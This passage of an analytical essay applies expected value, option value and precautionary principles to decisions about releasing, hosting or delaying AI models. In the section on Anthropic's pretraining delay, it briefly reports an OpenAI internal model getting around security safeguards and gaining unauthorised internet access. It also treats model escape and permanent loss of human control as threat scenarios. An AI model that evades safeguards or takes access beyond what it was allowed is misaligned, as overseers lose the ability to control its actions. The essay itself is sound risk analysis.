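Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use this arithmetic in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* to argue against ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A gambler who loses everything can't make later bets, however good they would have been. Someone who accepts a one-off risk of ruin because it is tiny has the same reason to accept the next one, and with enough repetitions the probability of ruin approaches 1. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat total ruin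 as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

They also measure harm by how much destruction there is and how long it lasts. They treat permanent destruction as infinite harm, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. They limit this argument to ruin that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction, and accept cost-benefit analysis for local harms.

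A defender of expected value can reply that the arithmetic of repetition shows only that it is a mistake to score each release alone. Suppose each successful release brings 1 unit of benefit, and ruin does 100 units of immediate damage and ends the series. A developer scoring one release alone compares the benefit of 1 with an expected damage of 0.1 and goes ahead. But ruin at the first release would also remove the benefits of the other 499, which are worth about 393 units once their own risks are included. The expected loss from ruin at the first release is therefore about 0.49, nearly five times the developer's estimate.

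The release is still worthwhile on these numbers. If ruin would also destroy 10,000 units of value unrelated to AI, the expected loss rises above 10 and the developer should not proceed. Expected value over the whole sequence can therefore favor either releasing or not releasing, depending on what ruin would destroy. This seems a good reply to the argument from repetition. It also means that risk reduction is most valuable early in the series, because a safeguard added before the first release protects the benefits of all the later ones.

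In practice, nobody may be responsible for the whole sequence, since each developer answers only for its own small share of the risk. A regulator is better placed to add up the risks, but it needs comparable estimates from every developer to do so.

The 39% figure also holds only if the risks of the releases are independent. If all 500 models share one design, and there is a 0.1% chance that this design is ruinous, then either the first release causes ruin or none does, and the total risk stays at 0.1%. Real releases probably fall between these extremes, since models share some weaknesses but also become more capable. Repeated releases also don't make ruin certain if each is sufficiently safer than the last. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with every release, the total never exceeds 0.2%.

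The claim that permanent harm is infinite is harder to defend. It corresponds to the 0% row of the archive table, where future years count fully and never end. With any positive discount rate, a constant yearly loss has a finite total. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of it. If releasing a model and withholding it could each contribute to extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, even if one is a thousand times more likely to do so.

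### Separating catastrophe from failure to recover

To include permanence in an expected value, an assessor needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and how likely people are to recover from it. Writing p for the probability of catastrophe and Q for the probability of recovery, the expected loss is

p × [Q × temporary loss + (1 − Q) × permanent loss].

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, uses the same split for probabilities. Its Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once a catastrophe has happened, so it covers preserving what people still have as well as restoring what they lost. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% and Q is 95%, the chance of a permanent outcome is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. Raising Q to 98% cuts this to 0.04%. Achieving the same reduction through prevention alone would require lowering the chance of catastrophe from 2%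 to 0.8%. A score based only on the catastrophe would not reflect the benefit of emergency food stocks, backup communications or other help with recovery.

The paper also adds a separate term for permanent outcomes that happen without a catastrophe. For example, people could gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, without any disaster, until they had no way to take back control. If the chance of this was 0.3%, the total chance of a permanent outcome would be 0.4%, and any assessment that began with catastrophes would miss three-quarters of it.

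Q is hard to estimate because people must avoid three outcomes that can occur together: extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control. Suppose the chances of these outcomes after a catastrophe are 1%, 3% and 4%. The chance of at least one is 8% if they never occur together, but only 4% if the first two happen only when people also lose control. An assessor who estimates each chance correctly can therefore still be wrong about the combined chance by a factor of two.

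The paper gives no numerical estimates for AI. It warns against treating failure to recover by a certain date as permanent loss, so an assessor who can judge only the first 50 years should report the chance of recovery within 50 years. The expected-value formula can use that figure, but it also requires an assumption about what happens after those 50 years.

### When expected loss may have no finite value

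A deeper problem is that the expected loss from a catastrophe may not be finite if losses have no upper limit and their probabilities are very uncertain. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) derives this result, now known as the dismal theorem, under certain conditions. It can hold even if the worst outcomes are extremely unlikely.

The argument begins with uncertainty about how a system behaves, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Data can reduce this uncertainty, but records of ordinary conditions provide little information about extreme ones. The result is a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

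The other part of the argument is that, in many economic models of welfare, losing a given amount hurts people more the poorer they already are, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A simple version sets welfare at −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's level. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, welfare falls from −1 to −10, and if it falls to a hundredth, welfare falls to −100.

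Now suppose the first of these disasters has a probability of 1%, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Welfare | Contribution to expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | −10 | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | −100 | −0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | −1,000 | −0.1 |

Every further row would add another −0.1, so the total would fall without limit. If each disaster were instead 20 times less likely than the one before, each row would add half as much as the last, and the total would approach −0.2. The total therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall among events that nobody has observed. Weitzman concludes that fat tails can easily outweigh discounting, so even agreement on r might not settle how much to spend on prevention.

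The climate economist William Nordhaus treats infinite expected loss as an extreme case that comes from combining fat tails with unlimited exposure. A critic can therefore avoid the conclusion by rejecting either condition, and unlimited exposure is easier to reject. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, such as a quicker journey, which suggests that they don't regard even their own death as infinitely bad. If society's worst possible loss is also finite, so is the expected loss.

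This reply works against the strict theorem, but a finite answer may still be of little use. In the example, the expected welfare from these disasters is −0.3 if the limit comes after three rows and −1.0 if it comes after ten. The estimate more than triples in size because of an assumption that no evidence can test. Weitzman similarly argues that in cost-benefit analysis, expected value converges poorly without a plausible upper limit on losses, even as knowledge improves. In a later exchange with critics, Weitzman (2011) was more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical form of the theorem.

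The theorem concerns the size of a loss rather than its duration, and a temporary collapse could produce the same result if it was severe enough. Permanence makes the problem worse because a loss that never ends has no obvious upper limit unless discounting provides one. (Whether extremely small probabilities should count at all is a separate dispute, which bears on rules that put unrecoverable harm first.)

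This kind of uncertainty is common in AI risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts disagree about both how catastrophic scenarios would unfold and what numbers to assign to them. Most existing work describes several scenarios without assigning explicit probabilities to the uncertainty. This avoids an infinite total but leaves decision-makers without an expected value.

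### What quantitative AI risk models include

The quantitative models mostly estimate harm per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. AI available at the time raised the expected annual loss in seven of the nine, though Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

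None of the four inputs is recovery time, so a modeller who wants to count it has to include it in the damage per attack. For the two attacks on the waterworks, a damage figure based on first-year repair bills would be the same whether or not the aquifer recovered. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues also count only economic harm, although they recognise that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

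Their results contain a mild version of Weitzman's problem. Nine human experts gave such uneven estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies that a few very high values pulled the expected loss above the whole middle half of the distribution. The total stayed finite because the method caps every quantity. This is sensible for ransomware, where the victims' wealth limits the damage, but a cap would be harder to choose for a permanent loss of control over AI.

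*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare companies' thresholds, multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success. It estimates that public access to a model about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, about 73% of it from common attacks such as phishing. The inputs are illustrative, and the estimate leaves out any help AI gives to defenders. An annual total can be large because of many small, mostly repairable losses, and it doesn't show how much of the harm would be permanent.

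Anterola and colleagues also multiply harm by a number that represents how widely a model is available. Openly published weights can score above public access through a company's servers, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The number accounts for the extra exposure in a given year, but not for the developer's inability to withdraw the weights if the estimate proves too low. Being able to withdraw them is part of the value of keeping the decision open.

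For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to calculate expected deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to estimate them for attacks by individuals or very small groups. If AI gave these people substantial help with laboratory work and planning, and nobody added new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher death figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000.

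Righetti's six inputs run from the number of people with relevant skills to the deaths an epidemic would cause. They leave out whether society would recover and how long that would take. Counting deaths captures one kind of permanent loss, and probably most of the harm from an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, Righetti's central assumption. It would miss much more of the harm from an epidemic severe enough to prevent civilisation from recovering. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also leaves out recovery. Its median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, but such an epidemic counts the same whether the disruption lasts two years or fifty.

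Other methods set a time horizon. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a specified period, and the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged severity with a five-year horizon. A permanent loss can keep its full value if the horizon limits only when the harm begins. If the horizon also limits which damage counts, then at a 3% discount rate five years includes only about 14% of the total value of a permanent loss that is the same size every year.

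In their evaluation of company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's risk score that includes duration. The developer adds duration to speed of onset, then multiplies the sum by frequency and by a measure of how hard the hazard is to detect and predict. Scores run from 1 to 64, and a sudden, permanent hazard can reach the maximum. But because the developer adds duration and speed of onset, a permanent harm that develops slowly can score the same as a brief one that strikes at once. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear how the developer scores each component.

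The most explicit treatment of recovery comes from two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They borrow from banking, where the expected loss on a loan depends on how much the bank can recover after a default. For an AI agent, they define severity as

magnitude × (1 − ψ),

where ψ is the probability that staff detect the harm in time multiplied by the probability that they can then repair it. If these are 90% and 80%, ψ is 72%, and the severity is 28% of the original magnitude. If repair is impossible, ψ is zero and the full magnitude remains. This puts recoverability inside the expected value instead of beside it. It still has no recovery time, so a harm that staff repair after ten years could count the same as one they repair overnight.

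Nagaraj and Lee also show why estimating each factor separately can give the wrong result. An attacker who makes an agent behave harmfully may also delete the logs that staff need to detect the harm, so the same attack makes harm more likely and recovery less likely. Suppose an agent is under attack 3% of the time. Normally it has a 1% chance of causing harm, and staff fail to repair 10% of harms. Under attack, these figures rise to 50% and 90%. Multiplying the average chance of harm by the average failure rate gives a 0.3% chance of unrepaired harm, but the true figure is 1.4%. In Nagaraj and Lee's own example, which uses illustrative numbers and also includes how far the harm spreads, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages.

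## The value of keeping a decision reversible

Even a complete expected-value score evaluates only one course of action. A developer whose planned release scores well might still do better by waiting until it knows more, or by releasing the model in a way it can reverse. Environmental economists developed a way to calculate this advantage in the 1970s, and their method applies to AI with few changes.

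### Arrow, Fisher and Henry

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop a stretch of wild land now or later, but can't undo the development. The planner doesn't yet know how the benefits of developing the land will compare with those of preserving it, but will know more by the later date. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who ignores this prospect of learning will be too ready to develop. To correct the error, the planner has to subtract an amount they called quasi-option value from the benefits of developing now. Even a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome has this reason to wait.

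Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Someone who expects better information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants made a portfolio decision and then an investment decision, and they responded to the prospect of information much as Henry's theory predicts.

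### A release decision in two periods

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is safe with probability 0.8. If it is safe, it brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. If it is unsafe, it does 30 of harm in each period it is available. Leaving discounting aside, the developer's options are worth:

| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Releases irrevocably now | 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) | 4 |
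| Waits one period, learns nothing, then releases | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Waits one period, learns the truth, releases only if safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Releases now, withdraws after one period if unsafe | 2 + 0.8 × 10 | 10 |

A developer that scored only the irrevocable release would get 4 and go ahead because this is above zero. It would give up half the value it could have had by waiting to learn the truth.

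*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines the term as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. In this example it is 8 − 2 = 6, which is also the expected harm from the unsafe release that the information prevents (0.2 × 30). If the chance of safety were 70%, releasing the model without learning more would have an expected value of −2 per period, so the developer would never release it. Learning the truth would then be worth 7, because the developer could release the model if it proved safe. Quasi-option value therefore measures what information is worth to someone who can still act on it, and that information can favour release.

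Waiting can be the worse choice even when quasi-option value is positive. If the model is 90% likely to be safe, the quasi-option value is 3, but irrevocable release is worth 12 and waiting to learn is worth 9. Irrevocable release is worth more than waiting here once the chance of safety exceeds about 86%. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct another economist, Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of preservation. They quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

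They agree with Freeman that a properly structured analysis already includes quasi-option value and that it shouldn't be added separately. The table's value of 8 for waiting includes the benefit of being able to choose again after learning more, so adding 6 would count that benefit twice. The premium corrects analyses that replace an uncertain quantity with its average and then treat the decision as final.

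In *Metis AI*, Li cites Arrow and Fisher to argue that expected-value optimisation is biased towards irreversible action because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. This is a fair criticism of one-shot scoring, but every figure in the table is an expected value. An optimiser avoids the bias if it compares plans that include later choices.

### What the developer can learn, and how

The example assumes that the developer learns the truth while waiting. If the developer can't, waiting is worth 2 and irrevocable release is worth 4. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, also says that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance.

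Most safety tests fall between these extremes. Suppose a test gives the right answer with probability a, whether the model is safe or not, and the developer releases only models that pass. Waiting is then worth

8a − 6(1 − a) = 14a − 6.

With a test that is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 6.6. At about 71% accuracy it is worth 4, the same as irrevocable release, and with a less accurate test, releasing at once is better. In this example, a poor test alone is therefore not a reason to delay. It does justify delay if the developer will use the time to improve the test, or if the unsafe outcome is much worse than a loss of 30.

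Some information about a resource may also come only from developing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of drilling exploratory wells off California to look for oil. They accept that it strengthens the case for some development, but think it is less common than independent learning, which comes from separate research, such as a biologist studying the medicinal properties of plants on uncleared land.

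Even when learning depends on development, a little development may be enough. Suppose an irrevocable release to a tenth of users would reveal the truth. The developer would get a tenth of the value of immediate release and nine-tenths of the value of an informed one, or 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.6. If it took release to half the users to reveal the truth, the total would be 6. Fisher and Hanemann therefore emphasise how quickly extra development stops producing extra information.

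AI developers learn about a model's risks both from testing it and from seeing how people use it. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but they will probably never anticipate everything millions of users will try. A staged release is a sensible way to study those uses, provided that people can recover from the early harm.

The power to recall a model is valuable only against harms that end when the model is withdrawn. The table assumes the harm is of this kind, and on that assumption revocable release is worth 10. Suppose instead that an unsafe model helps someone contaminate a city's aquifer with salt in the first period, and the city loses 30 in each period whether or not the model is still available. Withdrawing the model then prevents none of the loss, so revocable release is worth 2 + 8 − 6 = 4, the same as irrevocable release.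 Waiting and learning from tests is still worth 8.

### Dixit and Pindyck on investment

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600, which it can't recover, on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%.

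If the firm builds now, it can expect sales with a present value of $2,200 and a profit of $600. The usual rule in business schools is to invest whenever this figure is positive. But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises, which gives

0.5 × (−$1,600/1.1 + $3,000) ≈ $773.

Waiting is worth $173 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales and half the time never builds at all.

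Dixit and Pindyck also derive a general rule for a project whose value drifts up and down at random. The firm should invest only when the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost. In the simple case where the income lost by waiting, as a share of the project's value, equals the interest rate r,

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where σ measures how much the value fluctuates in a year. With an interest rate of 4% and fluctuations of 20%, β is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost. With fluctuations of 40%, it must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. Greater uncertainty raises the bar even if the average prospect stays the same.

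*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares Dixit and Pindyck's option value with Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, which can give different numbers for the same decision. For the AI release, quasi-option value is 6, because it compares waiting with and without learning. Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares the best plan when waiting is possible with the best plan when it isn't, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. The difference of 2 is the expected first-period benefit that the developer gives up by waiting. Anyone who reports an "option value" for delaying a release therefore needs to say which comparison they used.

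The rule assumes that the opportunity will still be there next year. A firm has less to gain from waiting if a competitor might take the whole market in the meantime, and AI developers often make this argument about each other.

### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's results hold for yes-or-no decisions, or where benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. When the decision is a matter of degree, such as how fast to scale up AI training, the prospect of learning more can favor either more or less caution now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews when the irreversibility effect holds.

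In 1980, Larry Epstein provided a general test for whether the prospect of better information should reduce or increase today's commitment. Let x be the size of that commitment, π the probabilities the decision-maker will hold after learning, and J(x, π) the best value then achievable. Better information reduces the best commitment today if the change in J from a slight rise in x is a concave function of π, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and increases it if the function is convex. This is because learning spreads beliefs out, towards "almost certainly safe" or "almost certainly dangerous", which lowers the average of a concave function and raises that of a convex one.

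The AI release decision satisfies the yes-or-no version of the test. If the developer has already released, its second-period value is linear in the probability of safety. If it has waited, it gets that same value when positive and zero otherwise. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a concave function, so the prospect of learning favours waiting.

One of Epstein's own examples is an apparent exception, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning it. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the firm may buy more machinery when it expects to learn the price than when it doesn't. Narain and colleagues reply that this is not a true exception under a less restrictive definition of flexibility.

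Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied how the prospect of better science affects precaution today. Someone who expects better science can respond to it later, so the future looks less threatening and there is less need to protect against it now. Whether this outweighs the case for caution depends on the person's attitude to risk. In models where the risk is small, they found that better information calls for more caution today if "absolute prudence" is more than twice "absolute risk aversion". Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes that person save.

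The welfare function −1/C, from the earlier discussion of unlimited losses, fails this condition because its prudence, 3/C, is less than twice its risk aversion, 2/C. By Gollier, Jullien and Treich's reasoning, a planner with this function who expected better climate science could reasonably allow more emissions today, even though the function treats extreme losses as so bad that their expected value can be infinite.

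Narain and colleagues think the irreversibility effect fails less often than the literature suggests. In their view, the published conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They accept two real exceptions, which they consider "somewhat special". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time, and holds when information is worth more to someone with more flexibility.

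The last condition is easy to check for published AI models. Evidence that a model is dangerous is much more useful to a developer that can still withhold the weights than to one that has already published them. The exceptions are therefore unlikely to weaken the case for caution about publication. They are a more serious objection to claims that uncertainty always favours slower AI progress.

### Irreversible costs of waiting

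In climate policy, delay and action both have irreversible effects, because emitted gases persist and money sunk into cutting emissions can't be recovered. Charles Kolstad compared the two effects in work published in 1996. The persistence of the gases constrains people only if they later want to take gas out of the air, since they can still choose to emit less. In Kolstad's numerical model, this constraint mattered less than the sunk cost of equipment, so the prospect of learning slightly weakened the case for strong early controls. Kolstad concluded that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one. The result depends on how the model represents damage, and a climate with a point of no return could well reverse it. But it shows that an irreversible harm on one side of a decision isn't enough to determine which choice the value of reversibility favors.

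The most serious irreversible harm from delaying AI is the deaths of people a useful model would have saved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The two-period example can include such deaths. If the model is safe, waiting already loses 10 in first-period benefits. Let D be the additional loss in the second period from patients who died in the first. Waiting and learning is then worth 0.8 × (10 − D). If D exceeds 5, this is less than the 4 from irrevocable release, so the developer should release at once if those are the only choices. A revocable release, if possible, is worth 10, because it treats the same patients in the first period and can still be withdrawn. Lives lost to delay therefore strongly support early access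 to a model, but give less reason to give up the ability to withdraw it.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that reversibility and retained option value are both matters of degree, and that delay can mean missing an opportunity. For example, a government that postpones a safety treaty to learn more might find that the other parties have lost interest. The comparison should also include the sunk costs of precaution, though these are usually easier to limit. If a developer spends $100 million on security for a model that proves harmless, its loss is limited to that money and any losses from the delay.

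### Economic models of AI adoption

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations, mainly because their assumptions about how people learn differ. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors that can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI, which raises productivity but may prove dangerous. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, whether or not more sectors adopt it.

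In this model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, a faster-improving technology is best adopted more slowly. Firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage, and regulating every sector alike helps but generally doesn't fully correct this.

A period without a disaster is evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause a disaster in the first period half the time. If no disaster occurs in that period, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A government can learn this way without adopting the technology itself if other countries already use it widely, but it learns much less if everyone is waiting.

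Joshua Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the model, regulators discover harms by watching people use AI, so faster adoption reveals problems sooner and lets regulators respond earlier. Gans concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

The two-period example gives the same result as Gans if only release can reveal whether the model is safe. Irrevocable release is worth 4, waiting is worth 2, and a release the developer can withdraw is worth 10. But the argument depends on both the adoption and the harm being reversible. If the harm from an unsafe model rises from 30 to 45 per period, a trial release is worth −1 + 8 = 7 when the harm ends on withdrawal. When the harm continues after withdrawal, a trial release is worth −1 + 8 − 9 = −2, so never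 releasing the model is better.

Gans's advice therefore suits harms such as biased hiring recommendations or small frauds, where regulators can study early cases and compensate the victims. It is much less suited to pandemics or a permanent loss of control over AI, where an early case may be the one that society needed to prevent. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is a better guide to those, although it treats years without a disaster as reassuring, and such years would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

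More recently, Li has applied this literature to the question of which tasks people should hand over to AI. Li argues that humans should lead, with AI in support, on work such as planning a cancer treatment, partly because the consequences are irreversible. Option value supports delaying an irreversible treatment decision if more tests would help and the patient can safely wait. But this applies whether a doctor or a machine decides, since either choice closes off the same alternatives, so option value doesn't by itself establish that humans should lead.

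### Hosted access and published weights

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one whose weights it has published. In the basic example, with harm of 30 per period that stops when use stops, hosting is worth 10 and publication 4. Publication would still pass Google's test of whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because its value is above zero, even though hosting would be worth more.

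This comparison understates the value of publication, which has benefits that hosting doesn't. Researchers can study the model's internals, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to another company, and users don't depend on the developer staying in business. Suppose these benefits are worth an extra b per period if the model is safe. Immediate publication is then worth 4 + 1.6b, which is more than permanent hosting when b exceeds 3.75.

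The developer can also host the model for one period and publish the weights in the next if the model proves safe. This plan is worth 10 + 0.8b. Immediate publication is better only if b exceeds 7.5, so openness would have to add more than three-quarters to the model's ordinary benefit. On these numbers, the option to publish later makes immediate publication hard to justify, even for someone who thinks openness is very valuable. The EU Code's suggestion that companies hold back the weights initially follows the same logic.

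The advantage of hosting also depends on the developer's willingness to withdraw a model that its customers rely on. If the developer would withdraw an unsafe model with probability w, hosting is worth 10 − 6(1 − w). This is less than the 8 from waiting and learning through tests when w is below two-thirds. A regulator's power to order a recall, which the European Commission has, therefore makes hosting more valuable if companies believe the regulator will use it.

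Theft can also make a hosted model irrevocable. If thieves have a 10% chance of taking the weights in the first period, and a stolen unsafe model does its full harm in the second, the expected value of hosting falls from 10 to 9.4. The loss is small because the harm in this example is small. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, good security could easily be worth more than the ability to withdraw access, because poorly secured weights may be stolen, and withdrawing access would not stop the thieves from using them.

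A developer that hosts a model can monitor how people use it with safeguards in place, but not what attackers could do after removing them. To find out without publishing the weights, the developer has to try removing the safeguards itself, as OpenAI recommends for models whose weights it plans to release. If an equally capable model is already public, observers can study that one instead.

### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

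In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, a step that comes long before release. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which delays the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

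Anthropic can easily reverse the delay by starting the run whenever it likes, but the theft or escape of a powerful model might be permanent. Option-value arguments require this asymmetry. However, Anthropic's stated reason for the delay is mostly that training will be safer in January, and only partly, if at all, that the company will know more by then. The Effective Altruism Forum essay treats these as separate reasons for delay.

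Quasi-option value measures only the benefit of knowing more, so it would undervalue a delay used to make the model safer. Suppose work on safeguards during the first period cuts the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 5%, but the developer learns nothing about whether it is actually safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8, the same as with perfect information, even though the quasi-option value is zero.

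Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the forecasting model used by the AI Futures Project, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Two or three days is very little time for society to prepare, but Anthropic's main reason for the delay was security. If the company's security is much better by January, the new model will be harder to steal even if its abilities arrive on nearly the same date. The estimate is a stronger argument against the idea that the delay gives governments or outside researchers time to learn anything useful.

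How much Anthropic gives up by delaying is also disputed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one pretraining run and would have spent the interval on later stages of training anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic loses less ground by waiting when competitors delay too. A lead over competitors also has option value, since a company that has used up its lead may feel less able to pause when it finds stronger evidence of danger.

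Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. These delays could add up. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this practice throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If the wait were instead the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the estimated delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

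In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

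The value of these delays depends on how long it takes to learn what matters. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland expects this to take many years of slower progress, and therefore to require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If Lifland is right, a developer that waits two months will still face almost the same uncertainty, and the wait will mainly help by improving security and providing practice for a longer one.

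## Precautionary rules for catastrophic and irreversible harm

Calculating expected value or option value requires a probability that a model is safe, and for some AI risks nobody can estimate one reliably. A precautionary rule calls for protection against serious harm before its probability is well established. Some versions hold only that a lack of certainty doesn't justify delaying protection, while others require developers to prove safety.

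### Weak and strong precaution

Weak precaution holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The usual example is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and often got it too late to prevent severe damage.

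Strong precaution requires the proponent of an activity to show that it is safe. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists issued the Wingspread statement, which places the burden of proof on the proponent instead of the public.

Suppose studies disagree about whether a new model helps beginners grow a pathogen. Under weak precaution, a government can't use the disagreement as its reason for doing nothing, though it may still decide that a particular safeguard costs too much. Under strong precaution, the developer can't release the model until it has shown that the model gives no such help. Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a strong argument that their models won't commit sabotage is close to strong precaution, but it isn't binding.

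As in OpenAI's fifth criterion, the "or" in the Rio wording means that damage which is both serious and irreversible gets no extra weight.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that opponents of AI regulation use scientific uncertainty to dismiss calls for urgent action. If so, weak precaution is worth stating even though it can seem obvious. The paper also places the existential threat from AI among the scientifically unsettled risks that could in theory require precautionary regulation. The EU Code's precautionary recital is narrower because it only affects how companies identify risks.

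### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein proposes separate principles for the two kinds of harm. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle supports special precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible.

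The irreversible harm principle turns the option-value argument into a rule for regulators, so it also limits how much they should give up to keep a decision reversible. In the earlier release example, the ability to withdraw a model raised the expected value of releasing it from 4 to 10, so giving up more than 6 for that ability would be a mistake.

The catastrophic harm principle could apply to harm that isn't permanent, such as a financial collapse that takes ten years to repair, and it doesn't require the regulator to expect better information. Sunstein's reasons for the principle are that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of enormous losses, that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and much later benefits, and that probabilities may be unknown. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result, and only the third is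 a reason to depart from it.

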